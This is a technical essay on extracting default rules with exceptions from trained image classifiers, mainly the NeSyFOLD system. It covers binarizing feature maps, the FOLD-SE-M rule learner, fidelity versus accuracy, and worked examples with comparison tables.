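# Extracting default rules with exceptions from trained neural networks

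## Default rules, exceptions and rule extraction

Rule extraction derives readable if-then rules from a trained neural network. A neural network learns a task, such as naming the room in a photograph, from labelled examples, and stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers. People cannot tell from these numbers why the network gave a particular answer. Ciatto et al. (2025) trace the term "black box" to the lack of a symbolic form for this knowledge. Rule extraction, which researchers have worked on since the 1990s, puts the knowledge into symbolic form after training.

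Some extraction systems produce default rules. A default rule is a rule whose conclusion holds when its conditions hold, unless an exception applies. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, give this example of what their system of that name extracts from a network that classifies scenes:

```
target(X,'bathroom') :- not bed(X), bathtub(X), not ab1(X).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", with the conclusion on its left and the conditions on its right. Commas between conditions mean "and". `X` stands for any image, and `bed`, `bathtub` and `ab1` are predicates, which are true or false of a given image. In English, image X is a bathroom if it has a bathtub and no bed, unless the exception `ab1` applies.

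The system first produces the rule with numbers instead of English names, as `target(X,'2') :- not 3(X), 54(X), not ab1(X)`. Here 2 is the number of a class, and 3 and 54 are the numbers of two units inside the network, each of which is either active or inactive on a given image. A separate labelling step then names each unit based on the images on which it is most active, so unit 54 becomes "bathtub" and unit 3 becomes "bed". `not bed(X)` therefore means only that unit 3 is inactive, and the photograph may still contain a bed.

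### Defaults and their exceptions

Default rules come from the study of everyday reasoning, where most generalisations, such as "birds fly", have exceptions. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the version in classical logic: all birds fly, Tweety is a bird, therefore Tweety flies. In classical logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion. If Tweety turns out to be a penguin, and penguins do not fly, the premises contradict each other and at least one must be dropped.

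Default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, has a special kind of rule for such cases. In Reiter's notation, "birds fly unless they are penguins" is

```
bird(X) : M ¬penguin(X)
-----------------------
        flies(X)
```

The letter M abbreviates "it is consistent to believe that", and ¬ means "not". If X is a bird, and everything known is consistent with X not being a penguin, one may conclude that X flies. The same default as a logic-program rule is

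```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).
```

Padalkar and colleagues call `bird(X)` the default part of the rule and `not penguin(X)` the exception part. Here `not` means negation as failure, so `not penguin(X)` counts as true whenever `penguin(X)` does not follow from the program's facts and rules. If the program's only fact is `bird(tweety)`, then `flies(tweety)` follows. Adding the fact `penguin(tweety)` removes that conclusion. In a program whose rules don't use `not`, known as Horn clauses, adding a fact never removes a conclusion.

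Tudor and colleagues stress that failing to derive a statement is weaker than proving it false. A default rule needs only the weaker kind of negation, but answer set programming, the style of logic programming to which these rules belong, also has a second negation for the stronger claim. For example, `-flies(X) :- penguin(X)` states that penguins do not fly.

One rule can have several exceptions, and an exception can have conditions of its own. Rule learners, the algorithms that find rules to fit labelled examples, collect all this under an auxiliary predicate, the abnormality predicate. Given a bird that flies and a penguin that does not, the learner in Tudor and colleagues' example arrives at `flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab(X)` together with `ab(X) :- penguin(X)`. Ostriches would need only one more rule with `ab(X)` on the left, and the rule about flying would stay as it is. The predicate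 `ab1` in the bathroom rule does the same job. An invented continuation shows how exceptions nest:

```
target(X,'bathroom') :- not bed(X), bathtub(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X) :- stove(X), not ab2(X).
ab2(X) :- toilet(X).
```

An image with a bathtub and a stove is abnormal, so the first rule does not apply to it. If the image also has a toilet, `ab2` is true, so `ab1` fails and the first rule classifies the image as a bathroom.

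Programs of this kind are stratified, meaning that no predicate depends on its own negation, directly or through other rules. One can compute the answer in layers, first the facts about the image, then `ab2`, then `ab1`, then the class, so every `not` refers to something already settled. The pair `p :- not q` and `q :- not p` breaks this condition. Tudor and colleagues point out that it has two stable models, which are self-consistent sets of conclusions that the rules support. Only p is true in one and only q in the other, and nothing in the program favours either model. The single rule `p :- not p` has no stable model. A stratified program always has exactly one, which suits a classifier because it has to return one answer for each image.

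### Filters, feature maps and final layers

The facts about an image come from the network, which in most work on images is a convolutional neural network (CNN), a standard design for image recognition. The smallest unit of a neural network is the neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function. Ciatto et al. write this as y = σ(x · w), where x is the inputs, w the weights and σ the function. Neurons form layers, each of which takes its inputs from earlier layers. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the errors on the examples.

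A convolutional layer consists of filters (some papers say "kernels"). Each filter is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position of the image, computing a weighted sum each time. The sum is high where the image matches the pattern in the weights. These sums form a new grid, the filter's feature map, which shows roughly where the pattern occurs. Filters in the next layer work on these feature maps instead of the original pixels, so early filters tend to respond to edges and colours and later ones to larger arrangements. VGG16, the network in Padalkar and colleagues' experiments, has 512 filters in its last convolutional layer. Units 3 and 54 of the bathroom rule are filters in that layer. Padalkar and colleagues cite earlier research in which such filters acted as object detectors after training on scenes, and a later finding that one filter may respond to several concepts.

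The final layers, which follow the last convolutional layer, combine all the feature maps through further weighted sums and produce one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. NeSyFOLD reduces each feature map to a 1 or a 0, passes the resulting table to a rule learner, and replaces the final layers with the learned rules. The combined model is part network and part logic program.

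Vision transformers, a newer design, have no equally obvious place to make the cut. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called self-attention updates each list with information from all the others. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that this hampers rule extraction because information about any one concept spreads across the network, making isolated concepts hard to locate. NeSyViT, the method they describe for transformers, replaces the final classification layer with a new layer, trained so that few of its neurons are active at once and each neuron's value is close to 0 or 1. The rules then refer to the new layer's neurons.

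### Looking inside the network or only at its answers

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) classifies extraction methods by how much of the network they use, and the field still relies on this classification. *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (Diederich, 2008) restates its categories as pedagogical, decompositional and eclectic.

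Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and look for rules that link its inputs directly to its outputs. One example is Trepan, which Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Trepan grows a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the input. It chooses each question using at least 1,000 cases, some from the training data and some newly generated, and treats the network's answer on each case as correct. It does not use the network's weights, and Craven and Shavlik remark that it would work equally well on classifiers that are not neural networks.

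Decompositional methods derive a rule for each neuron and then combine these into rules for the whole network. Suppose a neuron has three inputs, each of them 0 or 1, with weights 3, 3 and 2, and becomes active when the weighted sum exceeds 4. The sum exceeds 4 exactly when two or more inputs are 1, so the neuron is equivalent to the rule "at least two of the three". To find such rules, a method has to search through subsets of a neuron's inputs. This takes a lot of computation because the number of subsets doubles with each added input, from 8 for three inputs to more than a million for twenty. Practical methods use heuristics to limit the search.

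Eclectic methods mix the two approaches. Padalkar and colleagues class NeSyFOLD as decompositional, presumably because its rules refer to activations inside the network, but the label fits only part of the procedure. The rule learner works from a table of activations and never examines the weights of the final layers, which its rules replace. For those layers, the method uses no more of the network's mechanism than Trepan does, so "eclectic" seems the better word.

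In July 2026, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, in *Symbols and Neurons*, reviewed 273 studies that connect symbolic methods with deep networks, nearly all from leading journals and conferences between 2017 and mid-2025. They count 79 studies that extract symbols from a finished network, 71 that build symbolic knowledge into the training, and 123 hybrids in which symbolic reasoning is part of the running system. Work on extraction has levelled off since 2020, while the rest of the field has accelerated. Under extraction of programs and logical clauses, the group closest to default rules, they list only nine works, one of them by Padalkar and colleagues. A combined model is hard to place in this scheme because the extraction leaves the original network unchanged, as the reviewers' definition requires, but the model that one then runs is a hybrid.

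### Accuracy, fidelity and size

Accuracy is the share of test cases on which a model gives the correct label. Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the rules give the same answer as the original network, right or wrong. Suppose that a network and a set of rules extracted from it both label 100 photographs of bathrooms and bedrooms, with these results:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
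| **Rules right** | 80 | 6 |
| **Rules wrong** | 10 | 4 |

The network is 90% accurate and the rules are 86% accurate. Fidelity is 84%, because the rules agree with the network on the 80 photographs that both classify correctly and the 4 that both get wrong. With only two classes, two wrong answers must be the same. The 6 photographs that only the rules classify correctly raise the rules' accuracy but lower their fidelity.

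An extracted tree's fidelity to the network can be higher or lower than its accuracy. On a set of heart-disease cases, Craven and Shavlik measured 94.1% fidelity and 81.8% accuracy for Trepan's tree, so the tree reproduced many of the network's mistakes. On a set of DNA sequences, the tree's fidelity was 85.7%, slightly below its accuracy of 87.6%.

The size of a rule set is the total number of predicate occurrences in its rule bodies, the parts to the right of `:-`. The three-rule bathroom program has size 6, with three occurrences in the first rule, two in the second and one in the third. Size serves as a measure of readability, which Padalkar and colleagues justify with experiments in which people found larger rule sets harder to interpret. Stan and colleagues observe that symbolic form alone does not make an explanation comprehensible, and that the naming and grouping of the conditions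 also matter. Size is therefore a rough measure, since naming filters 3 and 54 in a rule does not change the rule's size.

### Faithful or plausible

Rules can score well on all of these measures and still misdescribe how the network reaches its answers. Rules are faithful if the network's computation depends on their conditions and exceptions, and plausible if they make sense to a person, whether or not the network uses them.

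A network of one neuron can show the difference. Suppose the neuron has weights of +4 for a bathtub, +2 for a toilet, −3 for a stove and −4 for a bed, and answers "bathroom" when the weights of the objects present add up to more than 2. Its answers match those of the three-rule program for all sixteen combinations of these objects. The neuron only adds the weights and compares the sum with 2, so it has no step that corresponds to "unless". The rules are still faithful to it, because each of the four objects can change its answer.

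A second neuron could give the +2 weight to tiled walls and no weight to toilets. If tiles and toilets always occur together in the test photographs, the rules still have 100% fidelity and the exception about toilets still seems sensible, even though toilets don't affect the neuron's answer. A photograph with a bathtub, a stove, a toilet and bare plaster walls would reveal this, because the rules would give "bathroom" and the neuron would not.

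The second situation can easily arise with deep networks. Stan and colleagues warn that such networks can rely on correlations that happen to predict the label, which leads to explanations that look plausible but don't reflect the true causes. They also caution that converting continuous numbers into discrete conditions may make the extracted logic less faithful to the network. Sawant and Krejčí go further, arguing that extracted rules often approximate the network's decision boundary, which separates inputs that get different labels, without explaining the computation behind it.

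In a combined model, the rules are part of the computation and determine the class, but the original network's final layers produced their answers without any rules. Do the defaults and exceptions that a learner finds correspond to something in that network's computation, or do they only agree with its answers?

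## Turning activations into true and false

A rule learner needs facts that are either true or false, but a convolutional network produces grids of continuous numbers. Padalkar and colleagues convert these numbers to true or false after the network is trained. They give the rule learner a table with one row for each training image and one column for each filter. Sawant and Krejčí describe the same procedure in their 2026 review.

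### From feature map to fact

NeSyFOLD first computes the L2 norm of each feature map, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A four-cell map containing 3, 4, 0 and 0 has a norm of √(9 + 16) = 5. The norm measures how strongly the filter responded to the image as a whole.

Each filter then gets its own threshold θ, based on its norms over all the training images:

```
θ = α · (mean norm) + γ · (standard deviation of the norms)
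```

The user chooses α and γ, and Padalkar and colleagues set them to 0.6 and 0.7. Norms above the threshold become 1, and all others become 0.

Suppose one filter's norms on five training images are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11. The mean is 5. The squared distances from the mean are 9, 4, 1, 0 and 36, which average 10, so the standard deviation is √10, or about 3.16. The threshold is 0.6 × 5 + 0.7 × 3.16, or about 5.21, so the filter counts as active only on the last image.

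The logic program receives a fact for every 1 in an image's row, such as `54(img)` for filter 54. If filter 54 has a 0 instead, the program receives no fact for it, and negation as failure makes `not 54(img)` true. The image with norm 5 falls just short of the threshold, but the program treats it like an image to which the filter did not respond. New images go through the same steps, using the thresholds from the training images.

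### Where the threshold falls

Each threshold scales with its filter's norms. If all of a filter's norms double, its threshold doubles too, and the 1s and 0s stay the same. A filter is therefore not active more often just because its values are large throughout.

The drawback is that a predicate's truth depends on images other than the one it describes. If the last norm in the example is 6 instead of 11, the mean falls to 4, the standard deviation to 1.41 and the threshold to 3.39. The filter now counts as active on the images with norms 4 and 5, although those images haven't changed. Changing the settings can also change a predicate's truth. With the original norms, lowering γ from 0.7 to 0.6 would reduce the threshold to 4.90, and the filter would count as active on the image with norm 5.

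With α at 0.6 and γ at 0.7, the threshold is above the mean only if the standard deviation is more than four sevenths of the mean. A filter whose norms vary a lot is active only on images that give unusually large norms, while a filter whose norms hardly vary is active on almost all images. If every norm is the same, the threshold is 60% of that norm, so the column contains only 1s and is useless to a rule learner.

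The original network has no such cut-off. Two nearly identical feature maps, with norms of 5.2 and 5.3, have nearly the same effect on its final layers, but the predicate is false for the first and true for the second. Even if the network relies heavily on a filter, the extraction procedure sets the exact cut-off at which the rule's condition becomes true.

NeSyFOLD's procedure builds on that of an earlier system, ERIC (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020). *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ngan, Garcez and Townsend, 2022) describes ERIC's binarization in detail. ERIC uses the L1 norm, the sum of the entries' absolute values, so a strong response in one spot counts for less, relative to a weak response spread over the whole map, than it does under the L2 norm. The threshold is the filter's mean norm over the training images. ERIC writes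 −1 instead of 0 for "false", which makes no difference to the logic.

If the five norms in the example were L1 norms, ERIC's threshold would be 5 and again only the last image would count as active. With 6 in place of 11, the threshold would be 4, and ERIC would count two images as active, those with norms 5 and 6, where NeSyFOLD counts three. ERIC can also binarize several layers and approximate each with rules, but its developers report that chaining these approximations loses information.

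### What the 1s and 0s leave out

Padalkar and colleagues' experiments use images of 224 by 224 pixels. For an image this size, each of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 produces a map of 14 by 14 numbers, for a total of 100,352. NeSyFOLD reduces these to 512 norms, one per filter, and then converts each norm to a one or a zero.

Taking the norm discards where in the image the filter responded. A map with 3 and 4 in its top row has the same norm as one with 3 and 4 in its bottom row, or one with 2.5 in all four cells. A strong local response can therefore have the same norm as a weak response everywhere. Applying the threshold then discards most of the remaining information about strength. In the worked example, the images with norms 2 and 5 get the same truth value.

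The original final layers had access to both kinds of information. In the standard VGG16 design, the network shrinks each map to 7 by 7 numbers, and the next layer has a separate weight for each number. That layer can therefore treat a road across the bottom of a photograph differently from one at the side, which a single predicate for "road" cannot do. This might help to distinguish a highway from a driveway.

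How much position matters depends on the images. Ngan and colleagues trained a VGG16 network to classify front-facing portraits as male or female. For each filter, they combined the ten feature maps with the highest norms, and the result highlighted particular regions of the face. They point out that this works only because eyes, mouths and other parts of the face sit in roughly the same place in every portrait. On such images, the active filter already indicates roughly where the response is, so reducing a feature map to its norm loses less information than it does for photographs of rooms, where objects have no fixed place.

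Binarization discards how strongly each filter responds, which can remove information the network uses to classify images. Suppose a network has one filter for beds and one for desks, both with a threshold of 5, and labels an image "hotel room" if the bed filter responds more strongly and "home office" if the desk filter does. It labels an image with norms of 9 for beds and 6 for desks a hotel room, and one with 6 for beds and 9 for desks a home office. After binarization, both filters are active on both images, so no rule learner can find a rule about these two predicates that tells the images apart.

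In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) say that binarization after training is the root cause of the accuracy loss in combined models. Ordinary training tunes the filters' continuous outputs to suit the final layers, but does not push their norms into two well-separated groups, one high and one low. They instead train the filters to produce values close to 0 or 1, which reduces the accuracy loss considerably. This supports their diagnosis, but the same training also ties each class to a small set of filters, which may account for some of the improvement.

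Work on language models also suggests that weak activations carry information. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained sparse coders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. When they restricted the features to two values and put the result back into the model, its prediction error rose. They suspect that information normally carried by weak activations had moved into features that are active very often and hard to interpret. Their coders could adapt to the restriction during training, whereas NeSyFOLD applies its thresholds to a network trained without them.

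### Grouping similar filters

Several filters often respond to the same thing. In one run, the rules that NeSyFOLD extracted for bathrooms and bedrooms used seven filters that were all labelled "bed" (Padalkar and colleagues, appendix). A variant called NeSyFOLD-G merges such filters into one predicate. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel-Grouping for Improving Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2023) describes this variant in full.

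The procedure finds a filter's group using the ten images on which that filter has its highest norms. On each image, it compares the filter's feature map with those of all the other filters by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two maps have the same pattern, even if one is stronger overall, and 0 if they respond in entirely different places. Filters whose average similarity over the ten images exceeds a set limit (0.8 for the rule sets that Padalkar and Gupta print) join the group. Every filter gets its own group, and the groups can overlap.

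A group's norm on an image is the mean of its members' norms. The rest of the method is unchanged, including the threshold formula, α and γ. Position affects which filters are grouped together, but the final 1 or 0 still contains no information about it.

Padalkar and Gupta compared the two versions on eight sets of images, with five runs on each. The accuracies below are for the combined models.

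| Images | Accuracy, single filters | Accuracy, groups | Rule-set size, single filters | Rule-set size, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 92% | 93% | 28 | 11 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 84% | 86% | 49 | 31 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 92% | 92% | 26 | 18 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 79% | 80% | 60 | 53 |
| Five kinds of room | 64% | 65% | 131 | 83 |
| Ten kinds of room | 20% | 30% | 78 | 184 |
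| 43 traffic signs | 75% | 76% | 418 | 320 |
| Ten handwritten digits | 91% | 90% | 271 | 216 |

Grouping made the rule sets 12% to 61% smaller on every dataset except the one with ten kinds of room, and accuracy hardly changed. Padalkar and Gupta conclude that grouped filters give the rule learner more informative features. But readability probably improved less than size did, because a predicate for a group counts once towards the size of the rule set, no matter how many filters a reader would have to examine to find out what it responds to.

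With ten kinds of room, the rule learner found no rules in two of the five runs with single filters and in one of the five runs with groups. If the averages count these failures as zero, as the large spread between runs suggests, the successful runs were about 33% accurate with single filters and 38% with groups. Most of the apparent gain in accuracy would then come from fewer failed runs. The rule sets in the successful runs would also be much larger with groups, with an average size of about 230 compared with 130 for single filters.

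### Why more classes should mean more loss

In Padalkar and colleagues' main experiments, the combined model trails the original network by 5 percentage points with two room types, 10 with three, 21 with five and 28 with ten. They explain that a network needs more filters to represent more classes. The procedure then has to binarize more filters that matter, and binarizing each one loses some information.

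Knowing only whether a bed filter is on or off helps a lot in separating bedrooms from bathrooms. The set of ten rooms adds home offices, offices, conference rooms, waiting rooms and hotel rooms, many of which contain the same desks, chairs and tables. Telling these apart depends more on how much of each object there is and how the objects are arranged, which binarization removes.

Adding classes also lowers the threshold for a filter specific to one class, so the filter starts to count as active on images that excite it only moderately. Suppose a filter has a norm of 10 on every image of one class and 2 on all other images. With two classes of equal size, the mean is 6, the standard deviation is 4 and the threshold is 6.4. With ten classes of equal size, the mean is 2.8, the standard deviation is 2.4 and the threshold is only 3.36. If the filter has a norm of 5 on a new image, it counts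 as inactive with two classes and active with ten.

The original network is only 70% accurate on the ten rooms, and Padalkar and colleagues also attribute part of the problem to poorly trained filters that add noise to the table. In their main experiments, they therefore learned the rules from only the 10% of each class's images on which the network was most confident. The combined model then reached 42%, compared with 20% when they used all the training images.

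The number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, because the rules are about 90% accurate on ten handwritten digits. On 43 traffic signs, the combined model is 23 points behind the network, a smaller gap than on ten rooms. Padalkar and colleagues point out that signs have well-defined edges, which help filters learn good representations.

These gaps combine the information lost in turning activations into 1s and 0s with whatever the rule learner misses. Training an ordinary classifier on the same 1s and 0s would help separate the two losses. If its accuracy came close to the original network's, the table would still contain most of the necessary information, and most of the gap would come from the rules.

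## Learning defaults and exceptions from the activation table

FOLD-SE-M, the rule learner in NeSyFOLD, takes the table of 1s and 0s and the class of each training image, and returns a list of default rules with exceptions. The combined model classifies images using these rules in place of the network's final layers, so its answers can differ from the original network's.

The learner belongs to a family that began with FOLD (Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta, 2017, *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories*). *FOLD-SE* (Wang and Gupta, 2022) added a new way of scoring conditions and a limit that removes small rules. The M in FOLD-SE-M marks the version for more than two classes. The developers test these algorithms on ordinary tables, such as census and medical records.

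### Growing a rule and its exceptions

The learner builds one rule at a time. As Wang, Shakerin and Gupta (2022) explain in *FOLD-RM*, it first picks the class with the most images left to account for. Images of that class are the positives and all others are the negatives. The learner starts with a rule that has no conditions, and so puts every image in the class, and then proceeds as follows:

1. It adds the condition that best separates positives from negatives. A condition requires one filter to be either active or inactive. Images that don't meet it drop out.
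2. It compares the negatives that still meet every condition (the false positives) with the positives that do (the true positives). If there are more false positives than a set fraction of the true positives, it adds another condition. This fraction is a setting called "ratio".
3. Once the false positives are few enough, it swaps the two groups. The false positives become the positives, the true positives become the negatives, and the same procedure looks for rules that pick out the exceptions. These rules define an abnormality predicate, and they can have exceptions of their own.
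4. It discards the finished rule if the rule covers fewer positives than a minimum called "tail".

After each rule, the learner removes the positives that the rule covers and again picks the most common class among the remaining images. It stops when no images are left, or when it finds no acceptable rule for the most common class, even if other classes remain. The second condition may be why some runs with ten kinds of room produced no rules.

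According to Wang and colleagues, the swap is meant to reduce the number of rules in the program. Each condition that excludes negatives usually excludes some positives too, so leaving a few negatives in and listing them as exceptions lets one rule cover more images. Shakerin and colleagues add that exceptions differ from noise, meaning mislabelled or freak cases, because exceptions may share a pattern that a rule can express.

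The ratio defaults to 0.5, which allows one false positive for every two true positives. Wang and Gupta at one point define it the wrong way round, as true positives to false positives, but their pseudocode matches the description above.

### Scoring the conditions

The learner scores each candidate condition from four counts: the positives that meet it (tp), the negatives that meet it (fp), the negatives that don't (tn) and the positives that don't (fn). With N images in total, the score is

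```
score = − ( √(tp · fp) + √(tn · fn) ) / N
```

A condition that perfectly separates the two groups scores 0, and worse conditions score lower. The learner rules out any condition that gets more images wrong than right.

Wang and Gupta print a different formula, tp·fp/(tp + fp)² + tn·fn/(tn + fn)², with no minus sign and no square roots. For a condition with tp = 3, fn = 4, tn = 8 and fp = 0, it gives 0.22, but they report a score of −0.38. The version with square roots gives −0.38 and reproduces all the other scores in their example, so it is almost certainly the one they used.

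The choice of formula can halve the number of conditions in the rules, even though the formula has nothing to do with any particular network. Wang and Gupta put the new score into FOLD-R++, an earlier member of the family that used a standard measure called information gain. Over 18 tables of data, the average number of conditions in a rule set fell from 38.9 to 18.8, while average accuracy stayed at 88%. The same change made almost no difference to decision trees, and Wang and Gupta leave the reason open.

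### Six bedrooms and four living rooms

Suppose the table contains ten images and three filters:

| Images | Filter 12 | Filter 40 | Filter 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five bedrooms | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One bedroom | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two living rooms | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two living rooms | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the ratio at 0.8, the learner starts with bedrooms, the larger class. The condition "filter 12 is active" holds for all six bedrooms and two living rooms, so it scores −√(6 × 2)/10, or −0.35. The next-best conditions, "filter 7 is active" and "filter 7 is inactive," both score −0.45, so the learner chooses filter 12. The two living rooms are false positives, and 2 is less than 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, so the learner stops adding conditions and swaps the groups.

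The two living rooms are now the positives and the six bedrooms are the negatives. "Filter 40 is active" holds for both living rooms and one bedroom, and wins with a score of −√2/8, or −0.18. One false positive is fewer than 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the learner swaps again. It now has to separate that one bedroom from the two living rooms, which filter 7 does perfectly. The result is

```
target(X,'bedroom') :- 12(X), not ab1(X).
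ab1(X) :- 40(X), not ab2(X).
ab2(X) :- 7(X).
```

An image is a bedroom if filter 12 is active, unless filter 40 is also active. That exception does not apply if filter 7 is active. These three rules cover all six bedrooms and none of the living rooms. The learner handles the living rooms next.

A ratio of 0.3 leads to a different program. Two false positives are more than 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, so the learner adds a second condition before it considers exceptions. The best one is "filter 40 is inactive", which gives

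```
target(X,'bedroom') :- 12(X), not 40(X).
```

This rule covers five bedrooms and leaves the sixth to a later rule. Filter 40 now appears in an ordinary condition, whereas before it defined an exception that had its own exception. The network and the images are the same in both cases. Changing a setting of the learner can add an "unless" to an extracted rule or remove it, so an "unless" alone is not evidence that the network treats anything as an exception.

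### Dropping small rules

The tail applies to exceptions as well as to main rules. In the example with a ratio of 0.8, a tail of two images would remove the rule for `ab2`, which covers only one bedroom. The exception `ab1` would then block that bedroom, and the program would give it no class, because a later rule covering only that image would also fall below the minimum.

Wang and Gupta introduced the tail because later rules tend to fit accidents of the training data. They show this with census records, where the task is to predict whether a person earns at most $50,000 a year. FOLD-R++, which has no tail, learned nine rules, six of them for abnormality predicates. Two of the main rules covered 5,427 test cases, and the other seven rules covered three in total. FOLD-SE learned two rules without exceptions and was just as accurate, at 85%.

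On large image sets, the tail can remove exceptions that hundreds of images share. Padalkar and colleagues set it to 1% for the rule sets they print in a 2023 workshop paper. With ten classes of 4,000 training images each, 1% is 400 images, or a tenth of a class. At that setting, the rules could not include a real exception in the network's behaviour if fewer than 400 images shared it.

Small rule sets usually lose little accuracy on Wang and Gupta's tables, but there are exceptions. On the same set of brain-wave (EEG) recordings, a decision tree with 1,142 nodes was 85% accurate, FOLD-R++ was 72% accurate with an average rule-set size of 153, and FOLD-SE was 67% accurate with an average size of 12. A combined model may likewise lose some accuracy because the rule learner is designed to produce short programs, in addition to the accuracy already lost in binarization.

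### Negated conditions, abnormality predicates and rule order

A negated condition such as `not 40(X)` refers directly to one filter, whereas an abnormality predicate such as `ab1` is defined by its own rules. In the simplest case, the only rule for `ab1` is `ab1(X) :- 40(X)`, and `not ab1(X)` always has the same truth value as `not 40(X)`.

Rules can also have exceptions that appear nowhere in their text. The learner's interpreter tries the rules for the classes from the top and stops at the first one that applies, so each rule has an unstated condition that all the rules above it have failed. Padalkar and colleagues' workshop paper includes a program for kitchens, bedrooms and bathrooms that begins with these two rules, shortened here by leaving out `target` and `X`:

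```
kitchen :- cabinet1, not ab1, not ab2, not ab3.
bedroom :- bed1.
```

On its own, the bedroom rule classifies every image that activates filter `bed1` as a bedroom. But the kitchen rule comes first, and its exception for beds, `ab2`, applies only if `bed1` is active and another filter, `cabinet2`, is not. If both filters are active and nothing else blocks the kitchen rule, the rules classify the image as a kitchen. Padalkar and colleagues paraphrase the kitchen rule as requiring cabinets and no bed, which leaves out this case.

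Order can even make a rule useless. Their program for forest roads, driveways and desert roads has six rules for classes, of which these are the second, fifth and sixth:

```
driveway    :- house5_building2.
driveway    :- not house5_building2, not road2.
forest_road :- not road2.
```

The last rule can never apply, although Padalkar and colleagues use it to illustrate how order works and interpret it as catching forest roads that the earlier rules missed. An image that gets past the second rule has filter `house5_building2` inactive. To get past the fifth rule as well, it must have `road2` active, but the last rule requires `road2` to be inactive. This probably happens because the learner removes only the positive examples each rule covers. Forest roads that the second rule wrongly labels as driveways would then stay in the training data, and the learner would write a rule for images that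 never reach it.

Rules near the bottom can also contain conditions that make no difference. The web page for the published code, *FOLD-RM* by hwd404, shows a program that sorts 178 wines into three classes. One of its last two rules puts a wine in class 2 if its alcohol content is above 11.56, and the other does so if it is 11.56 or below, so together they put every remaining wine in class 2. If only one class remains in the training data, many conditions tie for the best score, and the learner's choice among them is arbitrary.

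A standard logic-program interpreter does not use the order in which rules are listed, so the order has to be written into the rules themselves. Otherwise, when two rules apply to the same image, the program's single stable model can contain two classes for it. Wang and colleagues therefore name each main rule and add explicit conditions, so that the second rule includes `not rule1(X)`, the third includes `not rule1(X)` and `not rule2(X)`, and so on. The wine program has five main rules and needs ten such conditions. The kitchen program has six and would need 15, which would raise its size from 19 to 34. Researchers usually leave these conditions out when they report rule-set size, which makes ordered programs look simpler than they are.

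### Justifying a single prediction

NeSyFOLD can explain an individual answer with s(CASP), an interpreter for answer set programs. The user lists an image's active filters as facts and asks a query, such as whether the image is a forest road. Tudor and colleagues explain that s(CASP) works backwards from the query, looking for a rule with the query on its left and trying to prove each condition on the right. The successful steps form the justification. If the query fails, s(CASP) justifies the failure by proving the query's negation.

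Padalkar and colleagues print the justification for one image that their program classifies as a forest road. The relevant rules, again shortened, are

```
forest_road :- trees2, not house4, not ab1.
ab1 :- not trees3, house3_building1.
```

Filter `trees2` is among the facts, so the first condition holds. There is no fact for `house4`, so `not house4` holds by negation as failure. To check `not ab1`, s(CASP) tries to prove `ab1` and fails at once, because `trees3` is active. All three conditions hold, so the image is classified as a forest road. The justification omits `house3_building1` because the exception has already failed and that filter's state no longer matters.

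The same method can explain why an image does not belong to a class. In the worked example, an image of a living room with filters 12 and 40 active is not a bedroom because `ab1` holds. `ab1` holds because filter 40 is active and there is no evidence for `ab2`, since filter 7 is inactive.

The forest-road justification is complete because it uses the first rule in the program. A justification that uses a later rule is complete only if it also shows why the earlier rules failed. Suppose an image has `trees2`, `trees3` and `house5_building2` active and `house4` inactive. The first rule classifies it as a forest road. But if a user asks s(CASP) whether it is a driveway, the query also succeeds on the program as printed, because `house5_building2` is active. The user can avoid this by asking for the class without naming one and taking only the first answer.

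The explicit conditions in the wine program solve the problem. The code page shows the justification for a wine that the program puts in class 1. The wine's flavanoid content is 3.0, above the required 2.03, and the exception for wines with little proline, an amino acid, does not apply. The justification also records that the preceding rule failed, because it requires a colour intensity of at most 3.4 and this wine's is 6.38.

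Every justification in NeSyFOLD stops at the activation table. A justification can show that the rules predicted a class because filter `trees2` was active, but not what in the image activated the filter or by how much its norm exceeded the threshold.

### NeSyFOLD compared with ERIC

Padalkar and colleagues (2024) compare NeSyFOLD with ERIC, the earlier system that inspired its binarization. ERIC derives its rules with an algorithm similar to a decision tree and has no abnormality predicates. The comparison uses scenes from the Places dataset and a set of German traffic signs. The NeSyFOLD figures are averages over five runs with VGG16 networks.

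| Images | Accuracy, original network | Fidelity, ERIC | Fidelity, NeSyFOLD | Accuracy, ERIC | Accuracy, NeSyFOLD | Size, ERIC | Size, NeSyFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 97% | 89% | 93% | 89% | 92% | 52 | 28 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 94% | 82% | 85% | 81% | 84% | 118 | 49 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 96% | – | 94% | 90% | 92% | 127 | 26 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 89% | – | 83% | 75% | 79% | 176 | 60 |
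| Five kinds of room | 85% | 65% | 67% | 63% | 64% | 171 | 131 |
| Ten kinds of room | 70% | 39% | 46% | 36% | 42% | 208 | 131 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73% | 75% | 73% | 75% | 626 | 418 |

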